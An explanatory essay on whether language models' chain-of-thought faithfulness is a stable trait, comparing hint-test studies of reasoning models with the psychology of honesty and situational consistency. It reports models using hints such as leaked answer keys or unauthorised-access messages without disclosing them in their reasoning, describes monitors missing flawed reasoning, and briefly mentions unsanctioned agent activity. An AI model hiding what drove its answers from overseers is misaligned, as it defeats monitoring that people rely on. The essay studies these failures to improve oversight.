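# Is a language model's reasoning transparency a stable trait or a property of situations?

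## What does it mean to call a model's reasoning transparent, and to call that a trait?

Reasoning transparency is the degree to which a language model's written reasoning shows what led to its answer. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out their steps before or alongside an answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Safety researchers value these texts because a person or a monitoring program can read them and catch a faulty inference or a bad plan before it does harm. This works only if the text reflects what led to the answer, so researchers test whether it does and often publish the result as one percentage per model.

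*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three such percentages for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek: 39%, 74.8% and 94.8%. These percentages contradict one another if they describe the model in general. They need not conflict if each describes the model only in a particular test, but then it is unclear what any of them implies about DeepSeek-R1 elsewhere. Which interpretation is right depends on what the percentages measure and on what makes a tendency a trait.

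### Transparency, faithfulness, honesty and sycophancy

A model can show its chain of thought without being transparent. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the visibility of the reasoning from its faithfulness to the underlying computation and its usefulness to a monitor. Reasoning can also be only partly visible. Some companies release only a summary of the raw reasoning, which can omit hedges and reversals and look more coherent than the original. Even when the reasoning is fully visible, a monitor can miss errors in it. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a model wrongly argued that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program overflow its memory. Three language models acting as a jury unanimously accepted the analysis, even though they had the code, the reasoning and the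 reference answer.

Most of the published percentages concern faithfulness, the match between what the written reasoning presents as influencing the answer and what actually influenced it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) groups the ways this match can fail into three types. A model may settle on an answer first and write a plausible justification afterwards. It may need the extra computation that writing provides, but produce text that does not reflect that computation. Or its choice and order of words may carry information that an ordinary reader cannot see. Each failure needs its own test. To look for hidden content, for instance, experimenters reword the reasoning and check whether the model's performance drops. The test behind all three DeepSeek-R1 figures looks only for justification after the fact, so even a perfect score would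 not rule out the other two failures.

A model is honest if it does not assert what it represents as false. To find out what a model represents as true, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asks it neutrally several times, then compares those replies with what it states under pressure to say something else. A model that sincerely reports a mistaken belief about the poverty rate is honest but inaccurate.

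Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or sparing the user more than the facts or merits warrant. A popular narrower definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to Sharma and colleagues, is the tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This definition covers agreement but not flattery. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates the two because a model can avoid adopting a user's position and still rate the user's essay far too highly.

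A model can answer honestly and still give unfaithful reasoning, as an invented example shows. A multiple-choice question asks which of four enzymes a drug blocks, and a model picks C. When the question is repeated with a line at the top saying that a professor favours B, the model picks B. Its chain of thought explains the chemistry of enzyme B but doesn't mention the professor. Later in the same conversation, the user asks neutrally which enzyme it is, and the model still answers B. That answer is honest because the model now represents B as true. But its reasoning is unfaithful, since it presents the chemistry as decisive when the line about the professor caused the switch.

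A model's reasoning can also be faithful when its answer is dishonest and sycophantic. Suppose the model still answered C to the neutral questions, but when the user mentioned the professor's view, it wrote in its chain of thought that C looks right but that it would answer B because the user trusts the professor.

Ren and colleagues count only explicit falsehoods as lies, not omissions. Silence about the professor could still be seen as a kind of deceit, but the narrower usage is useful here. If omissions counted, every unfaithful chain of thought would be dishonest by definition, and nobody could ask whether unfaithfulness and dishonesty tend to go together.

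### The hint test

Faithfulness is hard to score because nobody can look up what influenced a model's answer to an ordinary question. The hint test avoids this problem by planting a cause. An experimenter adds a hint, a cue that points to one particular answer, and checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models (whose parameters anyone can download), using 498 multiple-choice questions from two academic question sets. The procedure has four steps.

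1. In the baseline run, the model answers the question without a hint. The experimenter records the answer and the chain of thought.
2. In the hinted run, the model answers the same question with a hint that favours a wrong option. One hint in Young's set reports the opinion of a Stanford professor. Another tells the model that it chose this option in an earlier conversation, and another presents the option as coming from a leaked answer key.
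3. The experimenter keeps only the influenced cases, in which the answer changed from the baseline and landed on the hinted option. Answers that stayed put drop out, and so do answers that moved to some other option.
4. A judge decides, for each influenced case, whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The judge may be a list of text patterns such as "professor said", another language model, or a combination of the two.

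Of the 29,880 runs in which Young added a hint in words, 10,276 ended as influenced cases, about a third. The score is then a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced cases

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 200 questions, each with a hint that points away from its baseline answer. The model keeps its baseline answer on 125 questions, switches to an unrelated option on 15, and switches to the hinted option on 60. The judge finds that the model acknowledged the hint in 24 of those 60 runs, so the faithfulness rate is 24/60, or 40%. The rate excludes the other 140 runs.

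A second model that moves to the hinted option on only 10 questions, and whose reasoning acknowledges the hint on 4 of them, also scores 40%. Yet the first model produced 36 answers with an undisclosed influence and the second produced 6. Readers therefore cannot tell from a faithfulness rate how often they will meet a hidden influence unless they also know the share of runs in which hints succeed. Models in a comparison are also scored on different cases, because each is scored only on those where a hint influenced its answer. In Young's data, there were 554 such cases for MiniMax-M2.5 and 1,308 for Qwen3.5-27B. If a model resists weak hints, its score may mainly reflect how it responds to strong ones.

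Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might prompt the model to take a second look at option B, and that second look, written out in full, might determine its answer. The hint test would mark that chain of thought as unfaithful. It seems safest to read the rate as a measure of how often the model acknowledges the hint, which is good evidence about faithfulness but not the same thing.

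### What a trait claim adds

A trait is a tendency that differs between individuals and appears across many situations. For a language model, the situation is everything about a test except the model: the wording, type of hint, topic, difficulty, apparent audience and stakes. Calling faithfulness a trait therefore goes beyond recording what happened on 498 exam questions.

In *Character and Consistency*, the philosopher John Doris treats the claim that a person has a trait as a prediction that the person will behave accordingly in conditions relevant to that trait, with a probability markedly above chance. He adds that behaviour nearly everyone shows in a situation is weak evidence about any one person. Likewise, if almost every model mentions a leaked answer key, a mention is weak evidence about the model that made it. Doris also distinguishes stability, which is the same behaviour over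 repeated trials of similar conditions, from consistency, which is the same behaviour across widely different conditions. Running the professor hint on another thousand exam questions would test only stability. Testing consistency would require changing the hint, the task or the audience.

Psychologists argued for more than two decades over whether people have traits in this strict sense, and they drew a useful distinction between kinds of consistency.

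Level consistency, the strictest kind, requires a model to be about equally transparent in different situations. For example, a model that is transparent 40% of the time with professor hints would also be transparent about 40% of the time with leaked answer keys.

Rank-order consistency requires only that models keep their order relative to one another, even if all their levels shift. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter from a personality textbook, illustrates it with talkativeness. Almost everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at the motor vehicle office, but the most talkative person at the party is probably also the most talkative in the queue. Suppose one model scores 90%, 60% and 30% in three situations and another scores 70%, 40% and 10%. No single score describes either model, but the first is 20 points ahead in every situation. Researchers measure this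 consistency with a correlation. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) measures it for the personal values that language models express, correlating the models' order in one context with their order in another and averaging over all pairs of five contexts.

An if-then profile is a pattern of behaving differently in different kinds of situation. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) look for such profiles in people by first removing the effect each situation has on everyone, which leaves each individual's departures from the norm. Any set of scores will show some departures by chance, so a profile counts as stable only if it reappears in a separate sample of the same kinds of situation.

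The table gives invented faithfulness rates for two models, each tested on two separate sets of questions.

| Hint | Model A, first set | Model A, second set | Model B, first set | Model B, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 80% | 78% | 30% | 33% |
| Leaked answer key | 50% | 53% | 90% | 87% |
| Model's own earlier answer | 20% | 19% | 30% | 30% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

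Level consistency fails because Model A ranges from about 20% to 80% depending on the hint. Rank-order consistency fails too, because Model A is more faithful with the professor's opinion and Model B is more faithful with the other two hints. But the if-then profiles are very stable from the first set to the second. Someone who knew only the averages would conclude that the two models were equally faithful, and would badly misjudge either one with almost any hint.

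Such averages leave out the interaction, which is the part of behaviour explained only by the combination of model and situation, not by the average of either. In the first set, the overall average is 50% and the average for professor hints is 55%, so these hints raise scores by 5 points in general. Model A's average is 50%, so we would expect it to score 55% with a professor hint. It scores 80%, and the remaining 25 points are interaction. In the earlier example of the model that always leads by 20 points, the same calculation gives an interaction of zero.

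### What a score allows one to predict

People already use these scores to choose models, and the uses a score can support depend on which kind of consistency holds. In *Lie to Me*, Young names DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and GPT-OSS-120B as the models with the most reliable reasoning traces for applications that depend on monitoring. The evidence is from multiple-choice questions, and Young acknowledges that behaviour may differ on open-ended writing, programming and mathematics. The recommendation could still hold if all the models were less faithful on those tasks, provided their ranking stayed the same. A company that promises its monitor will miss no more than one in ten hidden influences also needs level consistency, which is a much stronger assumption.

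The situations that most worry safety researchers are very different from exams. Davies and Bearman describe unsanctioned activity by AI agents in 2026, involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face. OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity had it been running. If faithfulness is a trait, an overseer can use a score from exam questions to learn something about agents like these before anyone tests them at work. If it is a property of situations, the score is useful for predicting little beyond faithfulness on other exam questions with similar hints.

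Research on models' preferences gives some reason for caution. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between the same pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. Changing the task shifted the models' preferences far more than rewording the question did, and they conclude that a safety assurance obtained under one framing gives limited assurance under another. The study measured preferences rather than faithfulness, so it cannot settle the matter for chains of thought. It does show that a test result can hold when the questions are reworded but not when the model is given a different task.

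A stable if-then profile would fall between the two readings. It would belong to the model and let us predict its transparency, but only in kinds of situation that someone has already tested, and only if the tester correctly identified which features of a situation affect it.

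## What did psychologists find when they asked the same question about people?

Psychologists have argued for about a century over whether honesty is a stable trait or depends on the situation. In the 1920s, American schools were adopting character-building programmes, and most educators assumed that a child who learned honesty in the classroom would be honest elsewhere. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May of Teachers College, Columbia University, tested that assumption in the Character Education Inquiry and published the results in three volumes between 1928 and 1930.

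### Cheating, lying and stealing at school

To study deceit, Hartshorne and May gave 10,865 pupils an average of four hours of tests each. According to Fairchild's (2006) history of the project, they generally put a child in a situation where deceit was possible and recorded what the child did.

To test for cheating, the researchers gave the children a vocabulary test, copied their papers, and returned the originals at a later class with an answer key so that the children could mark their own work. An examiner took the teacher's place and did not supervise. The researchers then compared the papers with the copies to see who had changed answers to raise their score. In another test, children had to complete a block puzzle with their eyes shut. The researchers treated repeated success as evidence of peeping, because they put the odds of managing it three times in a row without peeping at 1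 in 4,096. To test for stealing, they left a dime in each child's box of puzzles, as though it belonged to a puzzle the class would not be using, and numbered the boxes so that they could see who had kept it. One test of lying was to ask the children whether they had cheated.

The full set of tests offered 22 chances to cheat in classwork, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework. Hartshorne and May abandoned a test based on copying from a neighbour because they could not be sure who had copied, even with the seating plan.

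Children who cheated on one test were only slightly more likely than others to cheat, lie or steal on the other tests. If honesty were a broad trait, the tendency should have been stronger. *Vindicating virtue* (Croom, 2014) gives an average correlation of about .20 between pairs of the project's measures of honesty, altruism and self-control. A correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly. If half of all children cheat on each of two tests, a correlation of .20 means that 60% of those who cheat on the first also cheat on the second, compared with 40% of those who were honest on the first.

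Hartshorne and May concluded that neither honesty nor deceit is a unified trait. Their doctrine of specificity held that a child's conduct depends on the situation, on what the child has learned in similar situations, and on how well the child understands what the act implies. They claimed to have measured deception only in the types of situation they had studied. Some of their other findings suggest that the children's own characteristics also mattered. For example, deception ran in families about as strongly as eye colour, and more intelligent children tended to be more honest.

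In 1963 the psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed the data and found a modest common factor, meaning one underlying dimension that all the tests partly reflected. This is consistent with the earlier results, because correlations of .20 already imply such a factor. If six tests all correlate at .20 with one another, a single dimension can account for a third of the variation in their scores, compared with at most a sixth if the tests are unrelated. So some children were more honest than others in general, but most of the variation had other sources.

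Later work on cheating found a similar pattern. In a study of college examinations from the 1960s, 46 students cheated at least once, and most of them did so more than once. This is evidence that they cheated repeatedly in examinations, but not that they were dishonest elsewhere. Consistency may also depend on age. Croom cites research in which moral behaviour was more closely interrelated in adolescents and adults than in children, which would make schoolchildren a poor basis for conclusions about people in general. Hartshorne and May found no material increase in consistency between the fifth and eighth grades, so any such change probably comes later. *How Little We Know About Character*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out that stealing is harder to assess because experimenters struggle to study actual theft rather than self-reports.

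### The challenge of 1968

Psychologists found similar inconsistency in traits other than honesty. In a 1929 study, Theodore Newcomb kept daily records of how 51 boys behaved in 21 situations at a summer camp, including how much each boy talked at meals, to learn whether outgoing boys were outgoing in every situation. Mischel (2004) recounts in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* that the average correlation across situations was about .14, which shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to change fields.

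Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* reviewed four decades of research on how consistently people behave. He reported that correlations between a measure of a trait, such as a questionnaire, and behaviour rarely exceeded .30 or .40. Correlations between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another were similarly low. He argued that psychologists had not demonstrated the broad consistencies that their theories of personality required, except possibly in intelligence. Mischel recalls that most personality psychologists read the book as an attempt to abolish their field.

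David Funder and Daniel Ozer replied in 1983 by expressing the effects of situations as correlations too. Social psychologists usually report these effects as differences between groups, which are hard to compare with correlations. Funder and Ozer converted several well-known results, including those of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, and the correlations were also about .30 to .40. So if a ceiling of .40 counts against traits, it counts against situations just as much. A correlation of .40 is also not trivial. In the example of the two cheating tests, it would mean that 70% of the children who cheated on the first test cheated again, compared with 30% of the others. Comparing traits with situations doesn't show that people are consistent, though, since behaviour may be hard to predict from either.

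Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen suggested in 1974 that a trait might apply to some people and not to others. If friendliness is not a meaningful dimension for someone, their behaviour will look erratic on tests of friendliness and lower the correlation for the whole group. They therefore predicted high consistency among people who described themselves as consistent, and their first results were encouraging.

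A more thorough test did not support them. Researchers at Carleton College repeatedly observed 63 students in classrooms, dormitories and the library, recording behaviour that undergraduates there had named as signs of conscientiousness. According to Mischel and Shoda, students who considered themselves consistent were not significantly more consistent across these situations than the others. They were, however, more stable from one occasion to the next within the same type of situation, which may be what they meant by calling themselves consistent.

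### What averaging can and cannot rescue

Seymour Epstein's reply, published in 1979, was statistical, and it became the standard defence of traits. A single act is a poor measure of a person, much as a single exam question is a poor measure of what a student knows about chemistry. Averaging over many acts lets the accidents cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists had used since the early twentieth century, gives the size of the improvement:

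reliability of the average = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between two single situations and k is the number of situations averaged. The reliability is the expected correlation between this average and an average over k other situations of the same kind. With r at .20 and k at 20, the numerator is 20 × .20 = 4, the denominator is 1 + 19 × .20 = 4.8, and the reliability is 4 ÷ 4.8, or about .83.

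We can treat a child's score in each situation as the sum of a constant part, which is the same everywhere, and a part specific to that situation. When single situations correlate at .20, the constant part accounts for 20% of the variance between children and the specific part for 80%. Averaging over 20 situations raises the correlation because it leaves the constant part unchanged but cuts the variance from the specific part to a twentieth, from 80 points to 4. The constant part then accounts for 20 of the remaining 24 points, which is again .83.

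By the same formula, Newcomb's .14 gives an average over all 21 of his situations a reliability of about .77. For five measures that correlate at .20, the formula gives .56, which fits Croom's report that correlations in the Hartshorne and May data rose to between .50 and .60 when the measures were combined in fives. Croom's main example needs some care, however, because its figure of .61 is the correlation between children's total scores for service to others and their reputations, not between two sets of honesty tests.

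An average of someone's behavior can be reliable and still predict a single act poorly. The table shows how well an average predicts two things if single situations correlate at .20.

| Situations in the average | Correlation with a second average of the same size | Correlation with behaviour in one new situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
| 5 | .56 | .33 |
| 20 | .83 | .41 |
| 50 | .93 | .43 |

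The last column never passes .45, the square root of .20, however many situations are averaged. More data about a child's past improves the estimate of the constant part, but the part specific to the new situation remains unknown. This limit is close to the ceiling Mischel reported, so his ceiling is roughly what one would expect if traits are real but modest. A school that averaged 20 tests could predict with some confidence which pupils will cheat most over a year, but it could not predict with much confidence whether a particular pupil will pocket the dime tomorrow.

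The formula also applies only if the new situations are of the same kind as the old ones. If tests of classroom cheating correlate more strongly with one another than with cheating at sport, an average over 20 classroom tests will predict cheating at sport less well than the .83 suggests.

### If-then profiles at a summer camp

Epstein's method averages a person's behavior across situations and treats the differences between situations as error. Mischel and Shoda object that this discards the person's if-then profile, the pattern of how their behavior changes from one situation to another. They compare averages to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but meteorologists who studied only climate would give up on forecasting the weather.

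Their evidence that such profiles are stable comes from a six-week residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, many of whom had problems with aggression and self-control. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. Earlier studies had defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodwork, but an hour of woodwork may include teasing, praise or neither. Mischel and Shoda's team instead asked children and staff to describe other campers, and noted the conditions under which they said a camper behaved a certain way, such as when someone teased him about his glasses. From these conditions they chose five situations: another child teased or threatened the camper, another child made a friendly approach, an adult gave praise, an adult gave a warning, and an adult imposed time out.

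The researchers then compared each child's profiles from two separate sets of observations. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the camp norm after an adult's warning but less aggressive than the norm when another child made a friendly approach. A second child was most aggressive in response to friendly approaches and unremarkable after warnings. The average correlation between a child's two profiles was .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk. If the departures from the norm had been random, these averages would have been close to zero.

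The evidence is firmer for verbal aggression than for whining. When the researchers looked only at the three unpleasant situations, the figure for verbal aggression was still .48, but the figure for whining fell to .08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each child's correlation is also a rough estimate, because it is based on only five points, or three in the narrower analysis. The published profiles cover aggression, compliance, whining and friendly talk, but not honesty.

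If-then profiles help explain the puzzle from the Carleton College study. When Mischel and Shoda reanalysed the data, the profiles of students who saw themselves as consistent had an average stability of nearly .5, while the other students' profiles were hardly stable at all. People who say they are consistent may be right about themselves, even though they do not behave the same way everywhere.

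To explain how such profiles arise, Mischel and Shoda propose that features of a situation activate a person's interpretations, expectations, feelings, goals and skills, which are connected differently in different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) gives the example of someone who becomes equally defensive when they perceive criticism at the office and at a bowling alley. An observer who sorted situations by perceived criticism rather than by location would see the connection between the two episodes and could predict the person's behaviour in a third place.

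The psychologist John Johnson objected in 1999 that this theory merely gives new names to desires, beliefs and abilities that everyone already recognises. He may be right about the vocabulary, but researchers have observed the profiles, whichever theory explains them. They have also found more direct ways to measure the profiles. *Modeling the mind* describes a method in which researchers observe the same person many times and estimate how much a behaviour changes with each key feature of the situation.

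### Traits as distributions, and situations that hide them

William Fleeson proposed to settle the person-situation debate by defining a trait as the whole distribution of a person's momentary states, instead of a single level. His paper *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* describes studies in which participants carry a handheld computer for a few weeks. Several times a day, they rate from 1 to 7 how extraverted, agreeable or conscientious they are being at that moment, and each person's ratings form a distribution. Fleeson later developed this idea into Whole Trait Theory, which adds an account of the mental processes that produce each state.

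The ratings partly supported both sides. A typical person's behaviour varied more between occasions than people's averages varied from each other, and as much as the person's emotions did. Yet people's averages in one week correlated at about .9 with their averages in another. An extravert in this sense is someone whose average extraversion is higher than other people's but who is still often quiet. Fleeson concludes that traits predict trends in behaviour very well but momentary behaviour poorly, as the Spearman-Brown formula implies.

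The .9 is high, but some of that stability may come from people's circumstances, since two ordinary weeks contain much the same mix of work, meals and company. In *Character and Consistency*, Doris argues that regular behaviour comes from regular situations rather than robust dispositions. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to observe the same people in circumstances that were new to them and see whether they still ranked in the same order.

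How much people differ also depends on what psychologists call situational strength. A strong situation leads nearly everyone to act the same way, while a weak one leaves room for individual differences. At the summer camp, praise from an adult was a strong situation, at least for physical aggression. Only one child all summer responded to it by attacking someone. The children differed so little in their response to praise that the researchers could not compute profiles for physical aggression across all five situations.

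Milgram's obedience study shows how a strong situation can hide differences between people. An experimenter told 40 men to give increasingly severe electric shocks to a man in another room, who was an actor and received none. Croom reports that all 40 continued to 300 volts, when the actor pounded on the wall. After that, 14 of them refused at various stages and the other 26 went on to the maximum of 450 volts. If Milgram had ended the session at 300 volts, he would have found no difference between the men. A low correlation between behavior in two situations can therefore mean that people lack a trait, or only that one of the situations made everyone behave the same way.

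### Do honest people exist?

Starting in the late 1990s, Doris and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, used this research to argue against a tradition in ethics that goes back to Aristotle and holds that a good person has firm and lasting virtues such as courage, compassion and honesty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs their argument, if most people had such virtues, well-designed experiments would show most people behaving virtuously across a wide range of relevant situations. Experiments do not show this, so the argument concludes that most people lack these virtues. This allows for a few truly virtuous people, though Harman sometimes went further and suggested that there may be no such thing as character.

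Most of the experiments Harman and Doris cite concern helping, not honesty. In one, Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of a public telephone for some callers and not for others. A woman then dropped a folder of papers in the caller's path. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped her pick them up, compared with 1 of the 25 who had not. Harman and Doris reason that a compassionate person's help would not depend on something so trivial. But the study is weak evidence. Its result, expressed as a correlation, is about .85, roughly twice the size of the situational effects that Funder and Ozer calculated, and according to the encyclopedia it has had replication problems. John Darley and Daniel Batson found a less extreme effect when they sent seminary students past a man slumped and groaning in an alley. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared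 with 10% of those in a great hurry.

Doris bases his discussion of honesty on Hartshorne and May, stressing that children behaved inconsistently even across quite similar situations. He still allows that individuals differ, but he replaces broad traits with "local" ones, which are stable over repeated encounters with nearly the same situation but do not extend far beyond it. On this view, a pupil might consistently be honest when marking a vocabulary test and dishonest when reporting sports results, and it would be a mistake to ask which behavior reveals the pupil's true character.

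In *Moral Character and Social Science Research* (2003), Montmarquet replies that the ordinary idea of honesty requires much less than Harman supposes. It requires that some people are significantly more honest than others, and that this explains some of the differences in how they behave in roughly similar conditions, but nobody has to be honest all the time. Burton's common factor and the reliably positive correlations give this claim some support. Other defenders of virtue ethics concede that most people lack the virtues but don't see this as a problem for their theory, since Aristotle thought virtue was rare.

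Much of this disagreement is about how consistent a person must be to count as honest. A correlation of .20 can reflect a real difference between people, which is what Montmarquet asks for. It is far too low for Doris, who asks for behaviour that others can confidently expect across very different situations. He could agree that a teacher with enough tests can find the most honest child in the class, and still deny that the teacher can rely on that child to be honest in the next test.

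## Does a model admit some influences on its answer more than others?

Hartshorne and May needed to give each child many different tests before they could call children inconsistent. The closest equivalent for a language model is to keep the questions the same and change the hint. If faithfulness is a broad trait, a model that often acknowledges one kind of hint should also acknowledge the other kinds more often than most models do.

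### The original six hints

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the usual set of hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects from law to physics, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The six hints were:

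- an opinion, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably A (sycophancy)
- an earlier answer attributed to the model itself (consistency)
- a black square next to one option, after a series of examples in which the square marked the right answer (visual pattern)
- a block of data about the question that included its answer (metadata)
- a few lines of program code that would accept only one answer (grader)
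- a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, together with the answer

On average, R1 acknowledged the hint in 39% of influenced cases and Claude in 25%, but Claude acknowledged at least two of the six hints more often than R1 did. VentureBeat's *Don't believe reasoning models' chains of thought, says Anthropic* gives rates of 41% for Claude and 19% for R1 on the unauthorised-access hint. Claude also sometimes mentioned the visual pattern, which R1 almost never did, according to the commentary *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful*.

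The order of other models has been more consistent. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested three reasoning models with seven cues. They counted a case as faithful only if the reasoning described how the cue affected the answer. Merely repeating the cue did not count. The table shows the four cues for which they describe results for all three models.

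| Cue | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 68% | 59% | 47% |
| A long argument for one option | 47% | 34% | 16% |
| A black square next to one option | 35% | 25% | 17% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 0% | 6% | 10% |

Level consistency fails badly, since R1's rate of admitting a cue's influence ranges from 6% to 59%. But the models keep the same order on the first three cues. The order reverses on the fourth, where the rates are all low and differ little. When another cue was used, a user replying "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", the rates were near zero for every model, so psychologists would call that cue a strong situation.

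### Twelve models and five hints

Three models are too few to establish much about rank order, so Young's experiment with 12 models is a better test. The table gives the faithfulness rates for five hints, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Young left out a sixth hint, which moved the favoured option to the top of the list, because it changed few answers and added no words for the reasoning to mention. The "all cases" column pools a model's influenced cases, and the last column gives each hint equal weight.

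| Model | Metadata | Grader | Stolen key | Sycophancy | Consistency | All cases | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 76.8% | 94.0% | 98.1% | 67.1% | 37.0% | 89.9% | 74.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% | 96.0% | 82.3% | 45.6% | 16.7% | 84.9% | 65.1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 75.7% | 74.0% | 92.9% | 78.4% | 42.0% | 81.0% | 72.6% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 79.8% | 66.5% | 96.9% | 48.0% | 13.9% | 75.3% | 61.0% |
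| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | 81.3% | 87.8% | 62.1% | 31.0% | 74.8% | 66.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 77.1% | 89.6% | 51.5% | 68.2% | 34.8% | 73.1% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 88.6% | 96.4% | 82.7% | 24.2% | 55.6% | 68.3% | 69.5% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 76.2% | 68.8% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 29.9% | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 74.8% | 59.0% | 58.6% | 54.4% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 59.3% | 62.5% | 63.7% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 56.9% | 53.6% |
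| QwQ-32B | 56.5% | 53.7% | 59.2% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 56.3% | 53.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.7% | 43.8% | 42.5% | 53.2% | 32.5% | 39.7% | 39.8% |

The models' pooled rates range from 39.7% to 89.9%, a spread of about 50 points. Pooling the cases by hint instead gives a range from 35.5% for consistency hints to 79.4% for the stolen answer key, a spread of 44 points. The choice of hint therefore matters about as much as the choice of model.

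Even that comparison overstates the models' share of the variation. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scores 89.9% partly because most of its influenced cases came from the hints it acknowledges most. When each hint counts equally, its score drops to 74.6% and the spread between models shrinks to 35 points. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two models Young recommends for applications that depend on monitoring, drops from second place to fifth. It acknowledges the grader hint 96% of the time and the consistency hint 17%.

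The most striking interaction between model and hint type is in Qwen3.5-27B, which acknowledges 96.4% of influential grader hints but only 24.2% of influential sycophancy hints. The model's equal-weight average is almost 8 points above the overall average, and the rate for sycophancy hints is about 5 points below the overall average. If these two differences simply added, Qwen3.5-27B would acknowledge about 65% of influential sycophancy hints, 41 points more than it does. Young describes this as behaviour specific to the type of hint rather than a uniform faithfulness trait.

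In the same calculation for all 60 combinations of model and hint, differences between hints account for 48% of the variance and differences between models for 18%. The remaining 34% comes from particular combinations of the two. Some of that 34% is sampling error, because some rates are based on only a few dozen cases. But if each hint's cases were spread evenly across the models, sampling error would explain only about a tenth of it.

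The models' rank order is correspondingly inconsistent from hint to hint. Across the 12 models, the rates for any two hints correlate at about .14 on average, the same as Newcomb found among boys at summer camp. By the Spearman-Brown formula, models' averages over five such hints would correlate at only about .45 with their averages over five others of the same mix.

The average correlation of .14 combines two very different patterns. The metadata, grader and stolen-key hints all present the answer as coming from an official key, and the rates at which models acknowledge them have correlations between .56 and .78. Their correlations with the other two hints, a professor's opinion and the model's own supposed earlier answer, are all between -.21 and .10. So these models seem to differ fairly consistently in how often they acknowledge a leaked answer, but this does little to predict whether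 they will acknowledge the other two hints.

Twelve models are a small sample. Without Seed-1.6-Flash, which has low rates on all three answer-key hints, the average correlation among those hints falls from .65 to .51. Without Qwen3.5-27B, the correlation between sycophancy and consistency hints rises from -.10 to .48, which would suggest a second cluster for social influence. The evidence for a narrow trait concerning leaked answers is fairly good, but the evidence for a second trait depends on whether one model is included.

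### Why some hints get acknowledged more

Young predicted that models would acknowledge subtle hints less often than overt ones. The subtle group included metadata and grader hints, and the overt group contained sycophancy, consistency and unethical hints. Models acknowledged metadata and grader hints much more often than sycophancy and consistency hints. Young calls the prediction partly supported because models acknowledged consistency hints least often, but those hints were in the overt group, so this result counts against the prediction.

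Young proposes dividing the influences into social pressure and rule-breaking instead. Training may encourage models to discuss ethical violations openly, so they mention a stolen key. It may also reward independent reasoning, which would discourage them from writing that they deferred to an expert or to their own earlier answer.

A simpler explanation may be the wording of the hints. Young's stolen-key hint included an instruction to use the information. The consistency hint included an instruction to reason independently, along with a suggestion that the model might want to consider its earlier answer. A model that follows such instructions would openly mention the stolen key and write an independent-looking argument after the consistency hint, whatever its attitude to rules or social pressure. The grader hint was also not very subtle, because it explained the grading system in plain English,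 whereas Chen and colleagues had used program code.

Other experiments have found nearly the opposite order. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that Anthropic's earlier evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 60% faithfulness with a sycophancy clue and 0% with the code clue. METR cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this contrast, because when its researchers changed how they presented the code and metadata clues, the faithfulness rates depended on details in ways that were hard to predict.

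*Unspoken Hints* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on mathematics and logic, and found that they tended to acknowledge sycophantic hints but use leaked answers without saying so. The models often referred to a hint when it gave the answer as an equation to work out, but they often adopted a bare answer without comment. *Unspoken Hints* suggests that training on human preferences leads models to please users openly but avoid mentioning leaks. Young's explanation is the reverse, though it appeals to the same kind of training.

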